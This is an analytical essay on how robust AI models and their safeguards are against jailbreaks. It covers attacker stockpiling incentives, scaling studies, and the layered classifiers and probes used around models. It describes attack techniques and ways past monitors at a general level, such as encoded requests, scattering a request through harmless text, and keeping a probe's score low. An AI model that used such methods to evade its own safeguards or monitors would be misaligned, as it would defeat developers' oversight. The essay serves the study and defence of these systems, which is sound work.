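Some attackers may have good jailbreaks and choose not to use them yet. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, argues that this could make current safeguards look stronger than they are. A jailbreak is more useful to an attacker on a more capable model, so the attacker has a reason to wait if using it now might reveal it to the developer.

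He also has a reason to hurry. Safeguards keep improving, and the developer or another attacker may discover the same weakness, so a jailbreak loses value even if its owner never uses it. The essay's author weighs the two considerations in a simple model. The chance that a jailbreak still works halves every *h* months, and the capability of AI models doubles every τ months. Each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today, so it is worth twice as much after one doubling and three times as much after two. If the attacker waits Δ months, the expected value is

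U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/τ).

The best time to wait is where this stops rising:

Δ* = *h*/ln 2 − τ,

or no time at all if the result is negative. The author takes τ to be 4.3 months, based on estimates by the research organisation METR of how fast the length of tasks that AI can complete is growing. Waiting then pays only if the half-life is longer than about three months. The table shows what the formula gives for several half-lives.

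| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance it still works by then | Expected value compared with using it today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about a day | almost 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 5 years | almost 7 years | 39% | 7.8 times |

The author cites an estimate that undisclosed flaws in ordinary software survive for roughly five years. An attacker seems very unlikely to hold a jailbreak for seven years, through 19 doublings of capability, so the model is more useful for short half-lives than long ones.

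Nobody has measured how long secret jailbreaks keep working. The number of 0DIN's catalogued jailbreaks that worked fell to about an eighth in a single release, from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, although the test on Fable 5 was incomplete. Secret jailbreaks probably last longer, because Anthropic could have seen many of the catalogued ones, but they can still fail when a developer changes its training or filters for other reasons. If they lost their value as quickly as the catalogued ones, attackers would do best to use them at once.

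Another assumption of the model is that an attacker has to choose between using a jailbreak now and saving it for later. An attacker who can use it on a few requests without the developer noticing can do both. That would also keep the jailbreak out of public reports, but the attacker would already be causing harm. Attackers also have little reason to hide jailbreaks from developers who don't patch known attacks. For instance, a public jailbreak made for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor also worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Stockpiling makes most sense against companies that respond quickly to reports, and these companies tend to have the systems that look most robust.

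The author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no direct evidence. It seems at least as plausible, as the author also suggests, that many skilled criminals and government hackers haven't seriously tried to jailbreak AI models because the models weren't yet useful enough to them. They would then have no jailbreaks to withhold, but public reports would still understate what attackers could do once they had a reason to try.

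Either way, withholding could most easily distort impressions based on public jailbreaks and on misuse that companies detect. AISI's experts and FAR.AI's search program don't save their attacks for a better model, so secrecy among criminals can't explain why these testers needed more time or money. Contestants might hold an attack back for a competition with bigger prizes, but a rival could find it first, and the 2025 agent competition gave extra rewards for speed and for being the first to break a model.

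Secrecy among attackers would also have to increase over time to create a false trend. If attackers always kept half of their best jailbreaks secret, public reports would understate the total by the same proportion every year, and the trend would be unaffected. In the essay's model, waiting becomes more attractive when capabilities grow faster and less attractive when safeguards improve, since each month taken off the half-life shortens the best wait by about 1.4 months. Developers who patch faster should therefore see a larger share of existing attacks.

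If attackers are waiting for more capable models, strong jailbreaks should start to appear after a large jump in model capabilities. Fable 5 was such a jump in cybersecurity, and Anthropic stated on 30 June 2026 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it. But the public had had access to the model for only about three days by then, so attackers had had very little chance to reveal any jailbreaks they had.

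## Experiments on model size, reasoning and adversarial training

A developer who releases a new model has usually made it bigger, trained it differently and changed the filters around it. If the new model is harder to attack, outsiders can't tell which change was responsible. Researchers have tested the effects of model size, the amount of reasoning and training on attacks by changing one at a time. Most of these experiments use small open models without outer filters, so they measure model robustness.

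### Bigger models without safety training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), several of them from FAR.AI, tested two families of models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. The Pythia family has ten models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. They also tested models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the newer Qwen2.5 family.

They turned most of the models into classifiers by replacing the part that picks the next word with one that picks a label. The six classification tasks were to decide whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, which of two conversations shows a more helpful assistant, which shows a more harmless one, whether two passwords match, and which of two words is longer. Even tiny models can do most of these tasks, and scoring them requires no judge because each label is either right or wrong. In a seventh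 task, they tested whether Qwen's chat models still refused harmful requests under attack.

Each attack adds a short string of tokens to the text. The simplest tries random strings, a second uses the gradient to choose replacement tokens, and a third, called BEAST, builds the string one token at a time and keeps the most promising versions. The attack success rate is the share of examples that the model got right before the attack and wrong after it, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks.

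Larger models were often, but not always, more robust. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Model size made no difference on word length. Larger Qwen models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

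Robustness rose steadily with model size on the refusal task. The chat models in that task had already received safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger models learned more from it. But they didn't compare chat models with and without the training to test this.

Whether larger models are more robust also depends on the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The success rates below are shares of 200 requests.

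| Attack | Success within ten steps, small model | Success within ten steps, large model | Rise in computation needed to break half of the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | 99% | 73% | 20 times |
| PAIR | 99% | 97% | 2.5 times |
| JailBroken (ready-made templates) | 99% | 94% | 2.8 times |

Most of the twentyfold rise comes from model size. The larger model is about 15 times as big, so each step of the gradient attack takes about 15 times as much compute. The success rates are better evidence of robustness, and they show a clear gain against the gradient attack but little difference against an attacker who can simply try templates.

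### How success grows with attack computation

Howe and colleagues found a much more regular pattern when they varied the attacker's computation. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ the computation spent, the relation is roughly

log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = *a* × log κ + *b*,

where *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to each model. The fraction ρ / (1 − ρ) is the odds of success, which are 1 to 99 for a success rate of 1% and 1 to 1 for a rate of 50%. Each time the attacker spends ten times as much, the odds are multiplied by 10^*a*. The table shows what this means for an attack that starts at 1%.

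| Computation | Success rate if *a* = 1 | Success rate if *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 1% | 1% |
| 10 times | 9.2% | 3.1% |
| 100 times | 50% | 9.2% |
| 1,000 times | 91% | 24% |
| 10,000 times | 99% | 50% |

A defence that lowers *b* multiplies the resources an attacker needs by the same factor at every success rate. Lowering *a* does more against an attacker with large resources, because each further increase raises his success rate by less. In the table, halving *a* raises the resources needed for a 50% success rate from 100 times the starting amount to 10,000 times.

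Larger models often had a slightly lower *a* when Howe and colleagues measured the attack's computation as a fraction of the computation used to train the target. Exceptions included BEAST on the spam task, where *a* was higher for larger Pythia models. The formula describes only the range they tested. Biroli's results on repeated attempts show that a curve fitted to small budgets can be badly wrong at large ones.

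### Capability and robustness across developers

The UK AI Security Institute found a weak correlation between capability and robustness among leading models (R² = 0.097). It measured capability by scores on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and robustness by how often attacks from the 2025 agent competition succeeded.

This means that a straight-line fit between GPQA score and robustness accounts for 9.7% of the variation in robustness between models. The correlation has a magnitude of about 0.31, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. GPQA scores are therefore little help in predicting how well a model withstands attacks.

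The figure doesn't show what would happen if one developer made its model more capable and changed nothing else. Suppose two companies have three models each, and the first invests much more in safeguards.

| Company | GPQA scores | Attack success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguards | 50%, 60%, 70% | 20%, 15%, 10% |
| Weak safeguards | 60%, 70%, 80% | 60%, 55%, 50% |

Within each company, a GPQA score ten points higher goes with an attack success rate five points lower. But when all six models are analyzed together, the correlation is weak (R² = 0.12) and the trend reverses, so more capable models appear easier to attack. This is because the difference between the companies hides the improvement within each one.

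If the Institute's chart covers the 19 models on which the competition's organisers reran the attacks, the sample is also too small to estimate the correlation precisely. A correlation of 0.31 across 19 models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.17 to 0.67, which includes both no correlation and a fairly strong one.

Studies of single model families give mixed results. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites one that found no link between size and jailbreak robustness within families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Another study found that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while models without that training did not. The second result fits what Howe and colleagues saw on the refusal task. Size may help mainly by making safety training more effective.

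A model's capability can also help the attacker. The Institute gives the example of an attacker who converses with a model in a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it can't understand.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. In OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning made o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. They didn't train the models on the attacks, and in nearly all the tests they changed only how long the models reasoned.

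Many of the tasks had one clearly correct response. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42 or give the right answer plus one. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings where the attacker injected instructions into a web page.

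Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They tried to make the model produce erotic, extremist, illicit or self-harm content.

| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
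| Success rate of attacks found at the other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attacks took about twice as many attempts to find at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, though 23 attempts is still not many. Each average comes from only 20 successful attacks, so if every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, the true ratio could plausibly be from 1.1 to 3.9. Because the order was random and the levels were hidden, this is good evidence that reasoning itself caused some of the improvement.

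Zaremba and colleagues report several exceptions. When an automated attacker could freely rewrite harmful requests, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It usually removed any sign of bad intent, leaving a question that the model's rules might allow. The researchers blame the automated judge for counting permitted answers as harmful. This explanation is partly convincing, but an attacker who gets useful information from a harmless-looking question has still succeeded. More reasoning also can't help much if the rules don't make clear whether the model should answer.

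An attacker can also try to make the model reason less. One such attack worked well against o1-mini and less well against o1-preview, though a monitor could flag unusually short reasoning. At all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops. Alternatively, the most confusing attacks may cause both the long reasoning and the failure.

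### Tests on other reasoning models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning limits between 100 and 16,000 tokens, and enforced them by cutting the model off or prompting it to continue. QwQ-32B ignored injected instructions about 75% of the time with the longest limit, up from 35% with the shortest. It also became better at not revealing secrets contained in its instructions. Longer reasoning made almost no difference on harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for instance, refused about 70% of them at every length.

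These gains were measured on the assumption that the attacker sees only the final answer. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning contained the material the attacker wanted, and by that measure longer reasoning made every kind of attack more successful. With longer reasoning, one 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% to under 20%. A longer text has more places where such material can appear. How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. A leaked password does the same damage in the reasoning as in the answer, but an injected instruction that the model mentions and then ignores may do none.

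A later experiment did find that more reasoning brought a large gain on harmful requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on requests that the model has to piece together from the text it reads. Averaged over texts of different lengths, the share of safe responses was 27.0% with low reasoning effort, 64.6% with medium and 80.4% with high. Going from medium to high more than doubled the length of the reasoning but produced a much smaller gain than going from low to medium.

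The results are compatible if reasoning mainly helps a model work out what somebody is asking or whose instructions it should follow. A plainly stated harmful request is already clear, so thinking for longer may not stop a model that tends to answer such requests.

Comparisons between models are less conclusive, because reasoning is rarely the only difference. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine frontier reasoning models against attacks over several turns. Most resisted these attacks significantly better than ordinary chat models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine.

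*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that longer reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already fairly robust, and that differences in model size don't explain this. It proposes that reasoning helps most when the attack resembles something in the training data. If so, training a model on attacks would also increase the robustness it gains from reasoning.

### Training on attacks

Howe and colleagues adversarially trained their classifiers in rounds. In each round, they ran the gradient attack on 200 examples against the current version of the model, added the results to a pool, and then trained the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some ordinary. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike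 the accuracy of adversarially trained image classifiers.

Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach the same robustness. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, and the search for new attacks also runs the model many times. The computation per example therefore grows in proportion to model size, while the number of examples needed falls more slowly than that.

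Canale quantified this by reanalysing Howe and colleagues' data, using a method registered in advance. On the spam task, the computation needed to bring the attack success rate down to 10% grew roughly as *N*^0.60, where *N* is model size, and the number of training examples fell as *N*^−0.42. A model 100 times as big would need about a seventh as many examples and 16 times as much computation. But bigger models also take far more computation to train originally, and the defence's computation fell as a share of that total, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

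The exponent of 0.60 is uncertain (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). Howe and colleagues gave small models up to 60 rounds and the largest only five, and strengthened the attacks more gradually over the longer runs. This may have made small models appear to need more compute to defend than necessary, in which case the true exponent is higher.

It is less clear why larger models need fewer examples. One plausible reason is that they generalize better from each attack. That would fit the larger models' better results when Howe and colleagues moved the attacking string to a different place in the text.

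### The balance between attacker and defender

Howe and colleagues then calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate on the spam task after different amounts of adversarial training. At every model size, doubling the training computation less than doubled the computation the attacker needed. If, for example, quadrupling the training computation only doubles the computation needed for an attack, and both sides keep quadrupling their computation, attacks will succeed more and more often.

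But the compute needed for an attack also rose with model size, by enough that the attacker's advantage shrank. Howe and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage at the sizes they tested, but that defenders could eventually gain it if the trend continues with much larger models. That prediction is extrapolated from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, and it also depends on the training method. They note that producing training examples with the gradient attack takes a lot of compute, so a more efficient method might give defenders the advantage sooner.

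The developer also has to train the model only once, and that training protects every conversation. The attacker's budget in this comparison covers a single input, so he has to spend it again for the next one. A universal jailbreak would remove that disadvantage, because he could reuse it for many requests.

### Attacks left out of training

A developer can't know in advance which attacks people will use, so it matters whether training on one kind of attack protects against others. The results so far vary widely.

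| Study | Attacks used in training | New attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues | Gradient attack at the end of the text | BEAST at the end of the text | Robustness carried over at all sizes |
| Howe and colleagues | Gradient attack at the end of the text | Gradient attack nine-tenths of the way through | Carried over mostly in larger models |
| Howe and colleagues | Gradient attack at the end of the text | Gradient attack at the start | No reliable improvement |
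| Canale (same data) | Random strings | Gradient attack | No model reached a success rate as low as 10% |
| Ehghaghi and colleagues | Attacks in ordinary language | Gradient attack | Success rate rose from 36% to 67% |

Robustness from adversarial training carried over best to attacks that were weaker than the training attack and put the adversarial string in the same place. An otherwise identical attack with the string at the start of the text defeated the training.

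The last row compares the chat model Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. The training made the model easier to attack with the gradient attack, but it cut the success rate of PAIR, which writes in ordinary language, from 98% to 75%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the worse result to the mismatch between the ordinary sentences in training and the strange strings that the gradient attack produces. This would explain why the training didn't help against that attack, but not why it made the model more vulnerable.

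Some researchers now train the attacker as well. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to attack GPT-4.1. One of them succeeded against GPT-4.1 with a single message on 71% to 79% of requests. Another, which attacks over several turns, succeeded 82% to 93% of the time against three models it had never been trained against. Models that had only had their refusals removed were poor attackers, so the skill came from the reinforcement learning.

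Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, used an attacker of this kind to test five reasoning models. They first trained each model on about 100 harmful requests, each paired with a disguised version. One method trained the model to give the same reply to both versions, while the other trained it to match its internal signals just before the reply. They then trained a new attacker against each defended model, so the models had not been trained on that attacker's attacks.

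The attacker succeeded against the undefended models nearly 100% of the time. After training on internal signals, its success rate fell to almost zero on three of the five models. Training on replies was less reliable. Both methods did worse against prompt injection, where neither protected Google's small Gemma 4 model from the adaptive attacker.

The results for gpt-oss-20b show that relying on a fixed set of attacks can lead a developer to choose the weaker defence. On one fixed set of injections, the attack success rate was 4.4% after training on replies and 29.6% after training on internal signals. Against the adaptive attacker, the order reversed, with 57.4% after training on replies and 37.0% after training on internal signals.

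The jailbreak results are the best sign in these experiments that training can protect against an attacker who wasn't part of it. But a language model wrote both the disguised requests used in training and the new attacks, so the two may have been fairly similar. Shah and colleagues were also testing their own defence, so outsiders would need to retest it, as Nasr and colleagues did with earlier defences.

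## What filters and monitors around the model have changed

Most of those experiments left out the filters and monitors that companies put around their models. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the fortyfold rise in the time experts needed to find an attack followed the addition of new refusal training, real-time monitoring, and more effort to find and fix jailbreaks. Only refusal training changes the model itself. If the other measures account for most of the rise, deployed systems have become more robust than the models inside them have.

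### How each layer raises the cost of a search

Refusal training forces an attacker to find a wording that the model can interpret but doesn't treat as harmful. It adds almost no computation when the model runs, but the model has to learn to refuse alongside its other tasks.

An input classifier checks the request before the main model answers. An output classifier checks the answer while the main model writes it, and can stop it partway. The attacker therefore needs a request that gets past the input classifier and produces an answer that gets past the output classifier but still contains what the attacker wanted.

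Other monitors check what happens between the request and the answer. Timm and colleagues recommend screening the model's written reasoning, where a disguised request may appear in plain words because the model has to work out what it means. A probe checks the model's internal activity. It takes numbers the model already calculates, multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. A probe therefore needs little enough computation for a company to run it on all its traffic.

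Patching shortens the time an attacker can use a jailbreak, though it doesn't make the first one take longer to find. Suppose a jailbreak costs $1,400 to find, about the price of the Institute's seven hours of expert time. An attacker who wants access all year pays this once if the jailbreak keeps working, but 26 times, or $36,400, if the company blocks each jailbreak after two weeks. After the US government restricted Fable 5 over the Amazon researchers' bypass, Anthropic had a new classifier ready in less than three weeks.

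Account bans can stop attackers before they find a working jailbreak. Bans work best against attackers who need thousands of attempts, because that many attempts usually trigger many alarms, but they do little against someone whose jailbreak works the first time.

### Passing two layers

Suppose an attack has to pass both an input classifier and an output classifier, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of attacks get past both, so an attacker who tries attacks at random needs 100 attempts on average, instead of 10 against one classifier.

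But the two classifiers may miss the same attacks, for instance because the developer trained both on the same examples. If they miss a share *a* and a share *b* of attacks, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that passes both is

*a* × *b* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*)).

| Correlation between misses | Attacks per 1,000 that pass both | Average attempts per success |
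|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 18 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 |

The second classifier adds nothing if the correlation is 1, but when the correlation is negative, each classifier tends to catch what the other misses. Anthropic aimed for something like this in 2025 by training its input classifier to block requests for answers in code, which the output classifier might not understand.

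*Constitutional Classifiers++* tests how much different monitors' judgements overlap on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. A probe and a separate classifier agreed less about which exchanges were suspicious than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with one classifier also let fewer attacks through than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. A likely reason is that the probe uses the guarded model's internal activity, while both classifiers read only the text.

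An attacker who can tell which layer stopped him may need far fewer attempts than the number in the table. If he can find a way past one layer first, and then a way past the other that keeps the first one working, he needs about 10 + 10 = 20 attempts instead of 100. Fable 5 users can see when its classifiers have blocked a request, which helps honest customers but also gives attackers some of this information.

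### The 2025 classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) measured what each layer contributed. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content (the "constitution"), had a language model generate examples of each, and trained an input and an output classifier on them. They then tested four versions of the system on a random tenth of the prompts from a human red-teaming exercise. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards.

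| Version | Attack success rate per prompt | Average prompts per success |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% | 6 |
| Refusal training | about 14% | 7 |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% | 50 |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% | 200 |

Refusal training stopped about an eighth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the classifiers stopped about 96% of the rest. This is strong evidence that most of the system's resistance came from outside the model.

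The participants wrote these prompts to get past the classifiers, often by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless. That probably explains why even the model without safety training gave a harmful answer to only 16% of them. An attacker could ask a model without classifiers more directly and would probably succeed more than 14% of the time, so the classifiers may matter even more than the table suggests. On the other hand, many common jailbreak techniques were already designed to defeat trained refusals, and attackers had had much less time to practise against the classifiers.

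A second test gave a similar result. Sharma and colleagues built new classifiers for chemical weapons and attacked them with automatically assembled jailbreaks, including 5,681 that used techniques left out of the training data. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers added. Every prompt had worked on a model without safety training, so refusals again stopped only about one in seven. The prompts were fixed, however, so an attacker who adapted to the classifiers would probably do better.

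The new classifiers raised the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more of the 5,000 sampled. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Human red-teamers tested an earlier prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a real product. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), competing for up to $15,000 per jailbreak. None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten target questions, even at half the normal detail. One seemed to, but only because a bug let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

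So people had attacked a system too strict to sell, while the version fit for sale had faced only automated tests.

### Their 2026 successor

Anthropic later had people attack classifiers with low refusal rates. The attackers got past the old pair by scattering a request through harmless material, or by disguising the answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. Anthropic replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the question and the answer together. It then reduced the compute needed by having a lightweight monitor screen every exchange and send only suspicious ones to a monitor that uses more compute. In the final version, the lightweight monitor is a probe.

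*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the results below. A serious breach is an attack that got answers to at least six of the eight target questions, judged by the same half-detail standard, and a universal one got answers to all eight.

| System and guarded model | Serious breaches | Universal | Classifier cost (oldest = 100) | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
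| Exchange classifier, Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages, Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier, Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. The newest system adds less than 1% to running costs, if the oldest system in the table added about as much as the 2025 classifiers did. False refusals fell by less than the paper's main comparison suggests. The paper compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but the oldest system in its table had a rate of only 0.073%.

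The gain in robustness is less certain. The rate of serious breaches was nearly four times as high on the oldest system as on the newest, but the newest had only one breach. If the two were equally robust, a difference at least this favourable to the newest system would occur about 15% of the time. Together, the three newer systems had 8 breaches in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest system's rate. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time, but Anthropic also changed the target questions and the payments partway through.

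Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system without finding a universal jailbreak. If their chance of success was the same in every hour, we can be 95% confident that finding one would take them at least 580 hours on average. This estimate applies only to people with similar skills and tools. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the previous version either, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The UK AI Security Institute's automated method of February 2026 also produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

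Account bans could add further protection. The participants made about 198,000 attempts and achieved one serious breach. If a company closed each account after 100 such attempts, an attacker with the same success rate would need about 2,000 accounts, and opening that many unnoticed might be harder than finding the jailbreak.

In the newest system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier and clears the rest by itself, unlike in the worked example, where the two layers simply run in a row. An attack that keeps the probe's score low therefore never reaches the second classifier. The developer can reduce this risk by making the probe very sensitive, since a false alarm at that stage only triggers a second check.

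### The same model with and without filters

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Mythos 5 has the relevant filters removed and is available only to a few trusted organisations. Any difference between the two on the same task must therefore come from the safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a test in which a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. Mythos 5 took full control of the engine with more than half of the flaws. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at the same tasks. Opus 4.8, which usually answers the blocked requests, passed about half as many of the test's milestones as Mythos 5. So Fable 5 refuses to help with exploits mostly because of its filters.

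However, nobody disguised the tasks, so the 407 flags show how much the filters cover, not how well they withstand an attacker. The safeguards also took an average of 27 turns to flag an attempt, so the model may have done some useful work before then.

SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* gives results from Anthropic's automated attacker, which had up to 400 turns and could go back and try again when blocked. It succeeded 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 5.4% against Fable 5. Because the two models differ in both their weights and their filters, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. Running the same attacker on Mythos 5 would show how much each contributed. Anthropic says that most of the tasks were simple and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones.

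Participants in an outside bounty made about 100,000 attempts over a total of 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks, each for a single task, and no universal one. But Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

Some of Fable 5's resistance came from its wide safety margin rather than from better detection. According to Anthropic, the filters at launch intervened in less than 5% of sessions and sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. The 2025 prototype was more extreme, refusing 44% of all requests, so it was bound to be hard to jailbreak. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model makes false alarms less annoying, which lets a company use stricter settings than customers would otherwise accept.

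### Prompt injection and the model's own share

Outer filters explain much less of the progress against prompt injection. Mythos 5 set its record score on Gray Swan's injection benchmark without safeguards, so its resistance must come mainly from the model itself. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, adding safeguards cut the attack success rate by only about a quarter. A filter for biological weapons can look for that subject, but an injected instruction can be about anything and may differ from a legitimate one only in who wrote it.

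The comparisons with and without filters also don't measure how the models' own robustness has changed. In 2025 refusal training stopped about one in seven working attacks, and a newer model might stop many more. To find out, researchers would have to run the same attacks on an old and a new model with the filters off. For biological and cyber misuse, there is good evidence that filters provide most of the resistance to attacks, and somewhat weaker evidence that they account for most of the increase in resistance.

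### Whether a jailbroken model is less useful

Safeguards might also help by forcing attackers to use methods that make the model perform worse. A request in an elaborate code may get past a filter, but the model then has to decode it and answer in code. In one test in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. Guessing gives 25%, so the second attack removed about 85% of the model's score above chance.

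In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this protection lasts as models improve. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from people experienced in attacking real products, to questions from five benchmarks of scientific knowledge and reasoning. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score. They measured the loss as the drop in accuracy divided by the model's normal accuracy.

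| Model | Average loss | Score of a model that normally gets 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% | about 54% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking effort | 7.7% | about 74% |

More capable models lose less performance when jailbroken, mainly because they are better at decoding. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks use some kind of encoding, and Haiku 4.5 often failed to understand the question at all. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on average on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Attackers may therefore get more help from a newer model for the same effort.

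The loss was greater on tasks that need more reasoning. Across all models, it averaged 21.8% on GPQA and 12.0% on a test of mostly factual biology. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without trained refusals lost 40% on an agentic task. Multiple-choice scores may therefore understate how much a clumsy jailbreak would hinder a long project, such as a cyberattack.

Attacks that are harder to find are not necessarily less useful, though. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, longer and more complicated jailbreaks tended to reduce the model's performance more. Some elaborate codes got past Anthropic's filters more than half the time, but reduced performance by about a third. The attacks from the UK AI Security Institute's automated method, however, got past the filters on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests and reduced the protected models' performance by less than 5%. The loss depends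 on how much an attack interferes with the task, and a long search may find one that barely interferes. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers arguing that a model is safe shouldn't count on jailbreaks making it less capable.

Limiting how many questions a jailbreak works on is a more reliable way to make it less useful. The most successful participant in the 2025 exercise got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues apply this rate to a project with many steps. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a full answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This is only a rough guide, because the attacker could look for the missing answers elsewhere.

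### Hosted products and released weights

Filters and monitors may be enough to protect a model that people can use only through its developer's servers, because every request passes through them, even if the model itself has weaknesses. Anthropic says that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, so it aims to make them take enough time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. It keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

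When jailbreaks are harder to find, the company has more chances to notice an attacker, because failed attempts leave records. A finished jailbreak that gets past the filters may not trigger an alarm, so the company's best chance to notice the attacker is often while he is still searching. It loses that chance if he buys the jailbreak from someone else or develops it on another service with similar filters. He can also switch to a less protected product, since the cost of an attack varies widely among the products on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

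The outer layers don't protect a model with public weights, because anyone can run it on their own computer without those layers. The developer also can't ban these users or see their failed attempts. In the 2025 layer test, removing the classifiers would have cut the average number of prompts per successful attack from 200 to about 7, and removing the refusals as well would have cut it to about 6.

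A developer who plans to release weights therefore has to build protection into the model itself. The UK AI Security Institute cites early evidence that leaving dangerous material out of the training data can keep a model from learning some harmful skills, but it is unclear how precisely this works in practice.

Open-weight models also limit how long filters on hosted models can keep a capability from attackers. The Institute's trends report put the gap between the best open and closed models at four to eight months in late 2025. If an open model catches up with a hosted one in a dangerous skill, attackers no longer need to get past the hosted model's filters. Until then, the filters give governments and companies time to prepare.
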